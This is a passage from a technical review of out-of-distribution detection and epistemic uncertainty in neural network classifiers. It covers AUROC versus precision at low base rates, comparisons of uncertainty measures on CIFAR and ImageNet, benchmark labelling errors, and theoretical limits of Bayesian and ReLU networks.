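where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An input whose score is one T away from the threshold has about a 16% chance of getting the opposite verdict. In the detector they analysed, T is larger for classes with few reference examples, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. In a skin-lesion dataset with 80 examples of the rarest class and 4,693 of the most common, this makes T almost eight times as large for the rarest class if the classes are equally spread out.

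Verdicts on unfamiliar inputs can be stable. Lee and Kang tested eleven OOD scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for nine of them, higher scores tended to go with more reproducible verdicts. Someone who withheld the verdicts with the highest scores, assuming they were the least certain, would therefore tend to withhold the most stable ones.

Finally, a measured error rate applies to inputs that nobody chose to defeat the score. An attacker who can see the score can search for an altered image that scores low. Even without seeing the score, an attacker can keep trying. If a detector misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 100 gets through is 63%.

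### A good ranking can give mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the detector's AUROC is about 0.98. Now suppose one input in a thousand is OOD. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. So only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

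The share of alarms that are right is the detector's precision. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, TPR the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags and FPR the share of normal inputs that it flags, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The same detector has a precision of 95% when half the inputs are OOD, as in a balanced benchmark, and 15% when one in a hundred is. Its AUROC is the same in all these cases because AUROC compares one OOD input with one normal input, however rare OOD inputs are. When one input in a thousand is OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct.

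The same arithmetic applies to real detectors of other rare events. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, the detector raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. At one attack per thousand runs, the formula gives a precision of 0.4%. Precision also depended on which harmless runs were in the data, because the detector flagged some kinds much more often than others.

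Developers can therefore be badly wrong if they treat precision as a fixed property of a detector. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data. In two of them, at least 82% of the items were positive, and the average precision was 0.955. In the third, where 10.5% were positive, precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 predicted by the formula.

The base rate can also affect which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of the images were AI-generated, an ensemble's alerts would be right 13% of the time, while those of a detector with far fewer false alarms would be right 57% of the time. When choosing a detector, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that will be used can matter more than the AUROC. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, the same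 detector was best on both measures for eight of nine types of anomaly, but not for the ninth.

A score with low precision can still be useful. With the detector in the example, a reviewer checks about 56 flagged inputs for each OOD input found, compared with 1,000 when checking at random. The detector may be worth using if each check takes a second, but may not be if each alarm stops a production line.

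### Uses that need the number itself

Other uses of epistemic uncertainty fail if the numbers are the wrong size, even when the ranking is perfect. One is deciding when to stop labelling. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning, describes rules that stop once the uncertainty estimates suggest that the model has converged. If a team stops when no example scores above 0.05, dividing all the scores by ten could make it stop much earlier with the same model. *Efficient Biological Data Acquisition through Inference Set Design* (2024) instead ends experiments when a probabilistic lower bound on the system's accuracy exceeds the required level, so the threshold applies to something users care about.

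Comparing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty also requires measures whose sizes are meaningful. A team might want to collect more examples if most of the uncertainty is epistemic and look for better features if most of it is aleatoric. For input A, the aleatoric part, measured by expected entropy, is 0.53 bits. The epistemic part is smaller than that using mutual information (0.21 bits) but larger using the pairwise measure (0.59 bits).

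A model whose average score is 0.02 doesn't necessarily know more than one whose average is 0.2. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) estimated mutual information for a small digit-recognition network, first with dropout and then by approximating how the network's predictions would change if the training examples had different weights. The two sets of estimates were correlated, so they might rank many inputs similarly. But the second method's estimates were about ten times smaller, so the two methods cannot both be right about the amount. Jain and Bates suggest that the second method misses the randomness of training because it starts from a single trained network.

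Setting a threshold in advance sometimes requires only a ranking. A developer who wants to flag about 5% of familiar inputs can set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on held-out familiar data. Weighing costs also requires knowing how large the uncertainty is. Suppose a wrong label costs €1,000 and a consultation that would reveal the true probabilities costs €20. On input B, the zero-one measure puts the avoidable error at 0.05, so the consultation is worth €50 on average, more than its price. If the true avoidable error is a third of that, the consultation is worth only about €17, and the user should not pay for it.

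Reporting a number to a user raises the same issue. A radiologist can make sense of "this scan scored higher than 98% of the scans we tested", which uses only the ranking. "The epistemic uncertainty is 0.2" is useful only if 0.2 refers to a definite quantity that someone can check, at least in experiments. One candidate is regret, the loss that better knowledge would prevent. Jürgens and colleagues propose another, the reference distribution, which is the spread of predictions from retraining the same model on fresh training sets from the same source.

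## How epistemic scores perform at detecting out-of-distribution inputs

To test how well an epistemic score detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, researchers train a network on one dataset and then score two groups of unseen inputs, one from the same source as the training data and one from a different source. They then compute the AUROC from the scores, or set a threshold and compute FPR@95.

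Hofman and colleagues ran a typical test with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and produced a spread of predictions using either an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout or a Laplace approximation. They scored 10,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 images from another dataset, so each AUROC summarises 100 million pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one image from the other dataset.

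The result depends on what researchers use as OOD data. In a semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes the network never learned, such as house numbers for a network trained on animals and vehicles. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, such as a photograph of a cat in fog. Researchers also distinguish near OOD data, from classes similar to the training classes, from far OOD data, which has little in common with them. Hofman and colleagues warn that an AUROC reflects the kind of shift as well as the quality of the uncertainty measure.

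### Comparing epistemic measures with each other

Hofman and colleagues compared mutual information with the Brier and zero-one versions of epistemic uncertainty. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROCs were:

| OOD images | Method | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects and animals in 100 other classes) | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
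| | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Places365 (scenes) | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| | Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| | Laplace | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

Mutual information came first in all nine comparisons, but it led the Brier version by at most 0.013. For ensembles tested on house numbers, the lead was 0.004, less than the standard deviation of 0.005 between runs. House numbers were only slightly easier to detect than CIFAR-100 images, although they look much less like the training data.

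The zero-one version did worse because it is exactly zero whenever all the networks favour the same class. Suppose this happens for 90% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Then, if we pair each familiar image with each unfamiliar one, 36% of the pairs are ties, which count as half correct, and in another 4% the familiar image scores higher. The AUROC therefore cannot exceed 0.78, even if the measure ranks every other pair correctly.

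The choice of measure mattered more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Here Hofman and colleagues used an EfficientNetV2-S, a larger pretrained network, with dropout and a Laplace approximation but no ensemble:

| OOD images | Method | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O (chosen to be difficult) | Dropout | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.550 |
| | Laplace | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |
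| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.876 | 0.753 | 0.721 |
| | Laplace | 0.935 | 0.892 | 0.894 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 0.809 | 0.744 | 0.671 |
| | Laplace | 0.811 | 0.732 | 0.780 |
| SVHN | Dropout | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |
| | Laplace | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 |

With dropout, mutual information detected house numbers almost perfectly, while the Brier version was not much better than chance, probably because it gives little weight to disagreement about classes with low probabilities. Suppose two networks each spread their probability evenly over 100 classes for an unfamiliar image, with no classes in common. Their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two networks, but the Brier version is only 0.005. For a familiar image, suppose they give the right class 0.9 and 0.7 and a single other class the rest. Mutual information then falls to 0.05 bits, but the Brier version rises to 0.02, so it ranks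 the familiar image above the unfamiliar one.

Hofman and colleagues also tested a network trained to recognise dishes of food, and mutual information reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 on all three OOD datasets. With a Laplace approximation, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.845 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, 0.935 for one trained on ImageNet and 0.998 for one trained on food. We can therefore learn little about a detector from its AUROC unless we know both the training dataset and the OOD dataset.

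These experiments compare epistemic measures only with each other. Each measure takes several predictions per input to compute, so it also matters whether they beat total uncertainty or a score from a single ordinary network.

### Corrupted photographs

Mucsányi and colleagues made a broader comparison under covariate shift, training ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with 18 uncertainty methods. The OOD images came from ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They used level two, which reduced the networks' accuracy by 27%.

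The Mahalanobis method, which scores images by their position in feature space, came first at severity two. It had an advantage there, because it needs examples of OOD images to tune its detector, and Mucsányi and colleagues had given it images corrupted at that severity. Ensembles overtook it at severity three, and at severities four and five it did worse than an ordinary network's own uncertainty, although the corruptions were more obvious. Tuning on one severity therefore did not carry over well to others. DDU, which also uses feature density but does not tune on OOD examples, came last at severity two with an AUROC of 0.675, so feature density did not guarantee good detection.

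For methods that produce a spread of predictions, Mucsányi and colleagues reported whichever of their fourteen summary measures detected OOD images best, and often it wasn't a disagreement measure. At corruption severity two, the most successful of these methods was the shallow ensemble, a single network with several output layers. With mutual information as its score, it did no better than an ordinary network. With a Gaussian-process output layer, expected entropy clearly beat the disagreement measures. With dropout, the two kinds of score were about equally good when the corruptions were mild, but disagreement fell behind as they became more severe.

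Across the methods tested on ImageNet, the aleatoric estimate almost always detected OOD images better than the epistemic one. Kendall and Gal had argued that the epistemic estimate should do better. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the result to the strong correlation between the two estimates. Noise and blur may also have helped the aleatoric estimate, because they remove detail and can make the right label less certain.

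Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis method again came first, but the order of the other methods changed. They advise developers to choose a method by testing on data of the size and kind expected in practice, because results on small datasets may not transfer.

### Simpler scores

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared mutual information directly with simpler scores. They trained a Bayesian ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 500 networks from its approximate posterior. They also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on the same number of images. Some of the scores use logits, the raw outputs that the softmax turns into probabilities. A low largest logit suggests that the image doesn't fit any class well. The AUROCs were:

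| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Total entropy | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Largest logit, averaged over the 500 networks | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Entropy of the ordinary network | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Largest logit of the ordinary network | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Mutual information was the worst of these scores on every dataset. It was close to chance on photographs of textures, where the entropy of a single ordinary network reached 0.96. To catch 95% of the textures, a detector would have wrongly flagged 55% of the CIFAR-10 images using mutual information, 16% using total entropy, and 11% using the averaged largest logit.

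The AUROC and the false-alarm rate together imply that, at thresholds that wrongly flagged fewer than 55% of the familiar images, mutual information caught on average less than a quarter of the textures. Flagging images at random would have caught about 27%. Many familiar images must therefore have had higher mutual information than most of the textures.

This can happen when the networks agree that an image is ambiguous. Andreas Kirsch (2021) suggested in an informal note that networks which handle unfamiliar inputs well might each give every class about the same probability. Total entropy would then be near its maximum and mutual information near zero. Raina and Schmah's prior, centred on weights pretrained on ImageNet, may also have kept the 500 networks too similar to disagree much.

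On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the networks had no pretraining, and mutual information did far better. With 5,000 training images, its average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 0.953. Total entropy, which is the entropy of the networks' average prediction, averaged 0.956, while the entropy of an ordinary network averaged 0.794. Using many networks clearly helped, but total entropy already captured almost all of the benefit, and measuring their disagreement separately added nothing on average.

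The best score on MNIST, with an average of 0.964, instead used the distance between an image's averaged logits and those of the nearest training images. It adjusted this distance according to how clearly the image belonged to one class.

Another common single-network score is the energy, −log Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit for class k. The sum is between 1 and K times its largest term, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the energy is therefore within log 10, or about 2.3, of the negative of the largest logit, so the two scores often rank inputs similarly.

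OpenOOD, a benchmark introduced in 2022, standardised near and far datasets so that researchers could compare such detectors on the same tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested feature distances on 24 dataset pairs of the kind OpenOOD uses, with ResNet-50s and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For each pair, Balachandran took the better of the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training examples. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 1.00 on the 18 far pairs, but only 0.635 on one near pair, in which a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 had to detect CIFAR-10 images. That pair is much harder because the 100 narrow classes in CIFAR-100 cover much of what the ten broad classes in CIFAR-10 contain.

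Feature distances need only one trained network and can work very well on inputs far from the training data, but they can fail when the new classes resemble the training classes. In Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 test, a single network's confidence was also a strong baseline. An epistemic score is worth the extra computation only if it detects the relevant shift better than these baselines do.

### Detection at low false-alarm rates

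If OOD inputs are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, therefore looked only at thresholds that wrongly flag less than 1% of familiar images. They reported the area under this part of the ROC curve, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doubling this value and subtracting 1 gives almost exactly the average share of OOD images caught at these thresholds, so 0.53 means about 6% and 0.75 means about 50%.

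Their ensembles had five networks with dropout left on, and each network made ten predictions per image. Everett and colleagues compared the mutual information of these predictions with plain confidence, the highest softmax probability. The last column gives mutual information after a special form of training:

| Training data | OOD data | Confidence | Mutual information | Mutual information, special training |
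|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| SVHN | Random noise | 0.51 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
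| 200 ImageNet classes | Adaptiope (product images) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Random noise | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The ensemble trained on digits detected random noise well at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but below that rate the share of noise images it caught fell to about 10%. A person would recognise these images as noise immediately. This failure barely lowers an ordinary AUROC, which averages over all false-alarm rates.

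Ordinary dropout ensembles scored 0.53 on two pairs but at least 0.97 on three others, so Everett and colleagues go too far in describing earlier methods in general as nearly random in this range. The dropout ensembles beat confidence on all ten pairs, unlike the Bayesian networks in Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 test. Everett and colleagues also report much lower values for a "deep ensemble", but its networks were trained on adversarial examples, so these results don't describe ordinary deep ensembles.

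The special training alters images slightly in the direction that lowers their mutual information, then penalises the ensemble unless its mutual information rises in proportion to the size of the alteration. The training greatly improved detection on MNIST but made it worse for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Accuracy fell by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet classes. Everett and colleagues also altered the OOD images themselves to lower their mutual information. Ordinary ensembles then scored between 0.50 and 0.70, while the specially trained ones still scored at least 0.75 on nine of the ten pairs.

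### Epistemic uncertainty that is too low

One might expect epistemic uncertainty to be higher in larger networks, which can fit the same data in more ways, and when there is little training data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested both expectations in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. They varied the width of the networks and the number of training images.

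On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. They found the same problem with ensembles of ResNet-18s, whose mutual information rose with more data until the training set reached about 1,000 images. Wimmer and colleagues had seen a similar rise when the training set grew from 1% to 2% of CIFAR-10.

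The hole also affected detection. For wide networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC against house numbers fell below 0.5, so house numbers tended to get lower epistemic scores than familiar images. The same reversal occurred with small networks trained on many images, a result Fellaji and Pennerath couldn't explain. The problem couldn't be spotted from accuracy, because for a given training set the wider networks were usually more accurate. Detection worked well when both the network and the training set were large.

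Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible explanation for the low values in large networks. Suppose we divide many networks into groups of M, average the predictions within each group and then measure disagreement between the group averages. The mutual information of all the individual networks splits exactly into two parts:

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

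As M grows, every group average approaches the same prediction, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. The variance of an average of M independent predictions is 1/M of the variance of one prediction. Mutual information is roughly proportional to variance when disagreement is small, so it also falls roughly as 1/M. If individual networks have a mutual information of 0.1 bits, groups of ten would have about 0.01 bits, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before.

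Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, because its layers combine the outputs of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree too little. He found that splitting large networks into varied sub-networks could recover some of the missing uncertainty, which supports the idea, though he notes that other explanations could also account for the effect of width.

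Epistemic scores can be low and still rank OOD inputs above familiar ones. Kirsch divided 24 ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes and tested them on images of house numbers. Mutual information collapsed as the groups grew, but the AUROC fell only slowly. He also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and tested them on images of clothing. Wider networks had lower mutual information and a smaller gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, yet their AUROC was slightly higher. A developer who replaced a small network with a wide one and kept the old threshold could therefore miss many more OOD inputs, even though the wide network ranks inputs slightly better.

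### Mistakes in the benchmarks

A poor AUROC can also result from a mistake in the test data. Balachandran found an AUROC of 0.326 while testing a detector that was not an epistemic score on scanned documents. The detector switched off parts of a network, measured how the network's internal representation of a document changed, and compared that change with those measured for the training documents.

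The test counted memos as OOD, but they were in both the network's training data and the detector's reference data, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC for memos rose to 0.911. With the Mahalanobis distance as the score, it rose from 0.555 to 0.937, and with the distance to the nearest training examples, from 0.634 to 0.924.

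To find such mistakes without retraining the model, Balachandran uses labels to train a simple classifier to separate the supposed OOD class from the rest. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly but detectors that don't use labels score below 0.65, the class may have been in the training data. In a controlled trial, this check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests. Among the 24 standard dataset pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a difficult pair with no leak. The mistake therefore seems to be a risk mainly when researchers build a near-OOD test by relabelling one of a dataset's own classes.

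Standard tests can have a different problem. Balachandran cites work by Bitterwolf and colleagues from 2023, which found that in some common OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images showed objects from ImageNet classes. If a share c of the supposed OOD images is really familiar and scores like other familiar images, a detector whose true AUROC is A will appear to have an AUROC of

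(1 − c)A + c/2

With half the images mislabelled, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75. Bitterwolf and colleagues released NINCO, a test set they checked by hand, to avoid this problem.

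## Why being uncertain and being out-of-distribution are different things

In some of the tests above, unfamiliar images got lower epistemic scores than familiar ones. Poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty may explain some of these failures. But even a perfect estimate could make a poor detector, because the best score for OOD detection is a different quantity.

### The best possible score

Let p_id(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs at x, and p_ood(x) the density of OOD inputs. Their likelihood ratio is

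r(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

A detector that flags every input whose ratio exceeds a threshold t catches at least as many OOD inputs as any other detector with the same false-alarm rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933).

To see why, let R be the set of inputs this detector flags and S the set some other detector flags. Inputs in R have a positive value of p_ood(x) − t·p_id(x), and inputs outside R do not. Going from S to R therefore adds only inputs where this difference is positive and drops only inputs where it is zero or negative. Summing the difference over each set gives

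TPR(R) − t·FPR(R) ≥ TPR(S) − t·FPR(S)

where TPR and FPR are, as before, the shares of OOD and in-distribution inputs flagged. If the two false-alarm rates are equal, R must catch at least as many OOD inputs as S. This holds at every false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

As Paplhám and colleagues point out, the ratio depends only on the two input densities, not on the labels or the prediction loss. If someone relabelled the training images by colour instead of by object, the best OOD detector would stay the same, but a classifier trained on the new labels would be uncertain about different images.

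The ratio depends on where the OOD inputs come from. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with a single feature. It is normally distributed with variance 1 for both kinds of input, with mean 0 for in-distribution inputs and mean 2 for OOD inputs. The ratio is then e^(2x − 2), so the best detector flags large values of x, and its AUROC is 0.92. A detector based on low in-distribution density reaches only 0.86 because it flags both tails, including inputs such as −5 that are very rare under both distributions but far more likely to be in-distribution than OOD.

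If the OOD inputs had mean −2, the detector that flags large values would have an AUROC of 0.08, so no single score is best for every kind of OOD data. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not just a fix for density scores that fail in deep learning. But estimating it requires examples of the OOD data or assumptions about it.

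Li and colleagues show how much the choice of examples matters. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the third class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### What a classifier's uncertainty is about

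Most OOD detectors use a classifier trained only on in-distribution data, so they don't need OOD examples. Li and colleagues argue that this approach is fundamentally mistaken.

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier is trained to tell the known classes apart, so a network that separates cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. Its uncertainty is about which known class fits the input best, assuming that one of them does. This uncertainty can be high for a familiar image that fits two classes, and low for an unfamiliar image that shares the features of one class. They conclude that better estimates of the same uncertainty cannot remove these errors in out-of-distribution detection.

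Small experiments support the premise about learning. A simple network trained on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 was as confident about dogs as about trucks. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of only 0.537.

The premise is weaker for large networks trained on varied data. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from OOD features, using labelled examples of both. With features from a large vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images, its error (one minus the AUROC) was still a little over 5% on a difficult dataset. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might reduce it. The linear classifier's result shows that the features contained much of the information needed to detect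 OOD inputs. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse because they had no OOD examples to show which features mattered.

To test familiar but ambiguous inputs, Li and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several labels. They compared these with images from ImageNet-OOD (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024), a dataset of classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. Scores based on logits separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Detection was better when the test used all kinds of ImageNet photographs instead of only ambiguous ones.

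Confident mistakes about unfamiliar inputs were common too. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on three OOD datasets and reported FPR@95, which in their paper is the share of OOD images a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The average was 66.5% for the highest softmax probability and above 60% for entropy, energy and the largest logit. Better models helped, but the rate stayed high. On ImageNet-OOD, the rate for the highest softmax probability was 77% with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the large vision transformer.

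All of these scores come from a single network, so they do not measure epistemic uncertainty. We can infer little about mutual information from the result for ambiguous photographs, because mutual information is low when networks agree that an image is ambiguous. Confident mistakes, however, are a problem for mutual information too. If every network in an ensemble learns the same features for telling cars from trucks, they may all confidently classify a dog as a truck, and their mutual information will be close to zero.

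### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with more data?

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be what identifies OOD inputs. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior would collapse onto one setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero, but OOD inputs would still exist.

They illustrated this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained a new last layer on its features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty about that layer's weights. As the training data grew, OOD detection got worse and its performance approached that of a network without a posterior.

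Unlike epistemic uncertainty, the likelihood ratio does not shrink as the training set grows, so Li and colleagues are right that the two quantities differ. But a detector only has to rank inputs, and their ranking by epistemic uncertainty can stay the same even when all the values shrink.

Consider a regression with one weight, y = wx + noise, where the prior variance of w and the noise variance are both 1. All n training examples have x = 1. Each example adds 1 to the inverse of the weight's variance, so the posterior variance of w is 1/(1 + n), and the epistemic variance of the prediction at x is

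x² / (1 + n)

This variance goes to zero everywhere as n grows, but at x = 10 it is always 100 times as large as at x = 1.

A Gaussian process behaves differently. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Take the local kernel e^(−(x − x′)²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls quickly towards zero as they move apart. With the same training examples and noise, the epistemic variance at x is

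1 − e^(−(x − 1)²) · n / (1 + n)

At x = 10 the exponential is e^(−81), so examples at x = 1 have practically no effect:

| Training examples | Regression, x = 1 | Regression, x = 10 | Gaussian process, x = 1 | Gaussian process, x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

In the regression, variance still ranks the unfamiliar input above the familiar one, but its value doesn't show how unfamiliar an input is. The familiar input has a variance of 1 before training, and the unfamiliar one has the same variance after 99 examples. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag x = 10 after 99 examples but miss it after 9,999. In the Gaussian process, more data make the unfamiliar input easier to detect, because only the familiar input's variance falls.

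Why, then, did detection get worse in the experiment with the last layer? Li and colleagues plotted the highest softmax probability of the averaged prediction. That score reflects the average logit as well as the spread. With two classes, let m be the average difference between the two logits and v its variance. A standard approximation for the averaged probability is

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

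Suppose a familiar input has m = 2 and v = 1, while an unfamiliar one has m = 6 and v = 100. The averaged probabilities are 0.84 and 0.72, so the model is less confident about the unfamiliar input. If more data divide both variances by 100, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.99, and the model is now more confident about the unfamiliar input. But the unfamiliar input's variance is still 100 times the familiar one's, so the ranking by variance is unchanged. The experiment therefore does not show that a ranking by epistemic uncertainty gets worse.

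For mutual information, though, the ranking can flip as well. Take a classifier with one weight that gives the first class the probability σ(wx), again with a prior variance of 1. Before training, the mutual information is 0.14 bits at x = 1 and 0.81 bits at x = 10. Now suppose that many examples at x = 1 bring the weight close to 1. For a small logit variance v, Toure and Stephens's approximation becomes

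mutual information ≈ ½ p(1 − p) v

in nats, where p is the predicted probability. The variance is still 100 times as large at x = 10, but p(1 − p) has fallen from 0.197 at x = 1 to 0.000045 at x = 10. The mutual information at x = 10 is therefore about 1/43 of its value at x = 1. Every plausible weight now gives almost the same confident answer there.

Given the argument from vanishing uncertainty, we can't use a fixed threshold or take a low value to mean that the input is familiar. But it doesn't follow that every epistemic ranking must get worse. In this classifier, the variance of the logit would still rank the two inputs correctly, while mutual information would not.

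### Far from the data in ReLU networks

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a related result for deep classifiers with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The possible patterns of active and inactive units divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

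If one feature of an input, such as a patient's blood pressure, increases without limit, the input moves in a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and enter it again, and there are finitely many regions, so the input eventually stays in one of them. Each logit then changes at a constant rate. If no two rates are equal, the probability of the class whose logit has the highest rate approaches 1.

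Every network in an ensemble goes through the same process, though they may end up certain of different classes. Ulmer and Cinà show that the highest probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the total entropy and the mutual information all converge to fixed values, which depend on how the networks' choices are divided and not on how far the input has moved. In an ensemble of five, the mutual information goes to 0 if all the networks favour the same class, and to 0.97 bits if three favour one class and two favour another.

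Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these models cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, but the theorem shows only that the score stops changing. Detection can still work if the score settles above the scores of familiar inputs. In their tests on a synthetic dataset with two features, an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse had fewer large regions of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one. The theorem also requires every logit to respond to the growing feature, a condition that can fail along a decision boundary parallel to that feature's axis. Because the theorem describes values that grow without limit, it is more relevant to a faulty sensor or a mistyped hospital record than to a photograph, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

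Bayesian averaging reduces overconfidence far from the data but may not remove it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, note that the output variance v of a finite Bayesian ReLU network grows with the square of the distance from the data. In the formula for the averaged probability, the mean output m and √v both grow in proportion to that distance, so their ratio approaches a constant and the averaged prediction can stay confident however far away the input is.

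To fix this, Kristiadi and colleagues add infinitely many ReLU features in the form of a Gaussian process. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance from the data, so √v outgrows m and the averaged probability approaches one half, where total uncertainty is highest. Predictions near the data remain as good as before. However, the fix does not help with an unfamiliar image whose features are close to those of familiar images.

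### When uncertainty should rise away from the data

Whether training examples in one region reduce uncertainty in another depends on which functions were plausible before training. A prior over a network's weights implies a prior over functions, because each setting of the weights is one function. In the regression above, every plausible function is a straight line through the origin, so an example at x = 1 also reduces uncertainty at x = 10. The lines all have the same value at x = 0, so the epistemic variance there is zero even though the training data has no inputs there. If the OOD inputs were at x = 0, they would have lower epistemic variance than every in-distribution input.

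D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give an even simpler case, in which only two functions are plausible and they differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, so it can't rank inputs. They conclude that Bayesian inference has no built-in connection to OOD detection. Uncertainty is reliably higher away from the data only if the plausible functions agree near the training examples and still disagree elsewhere.

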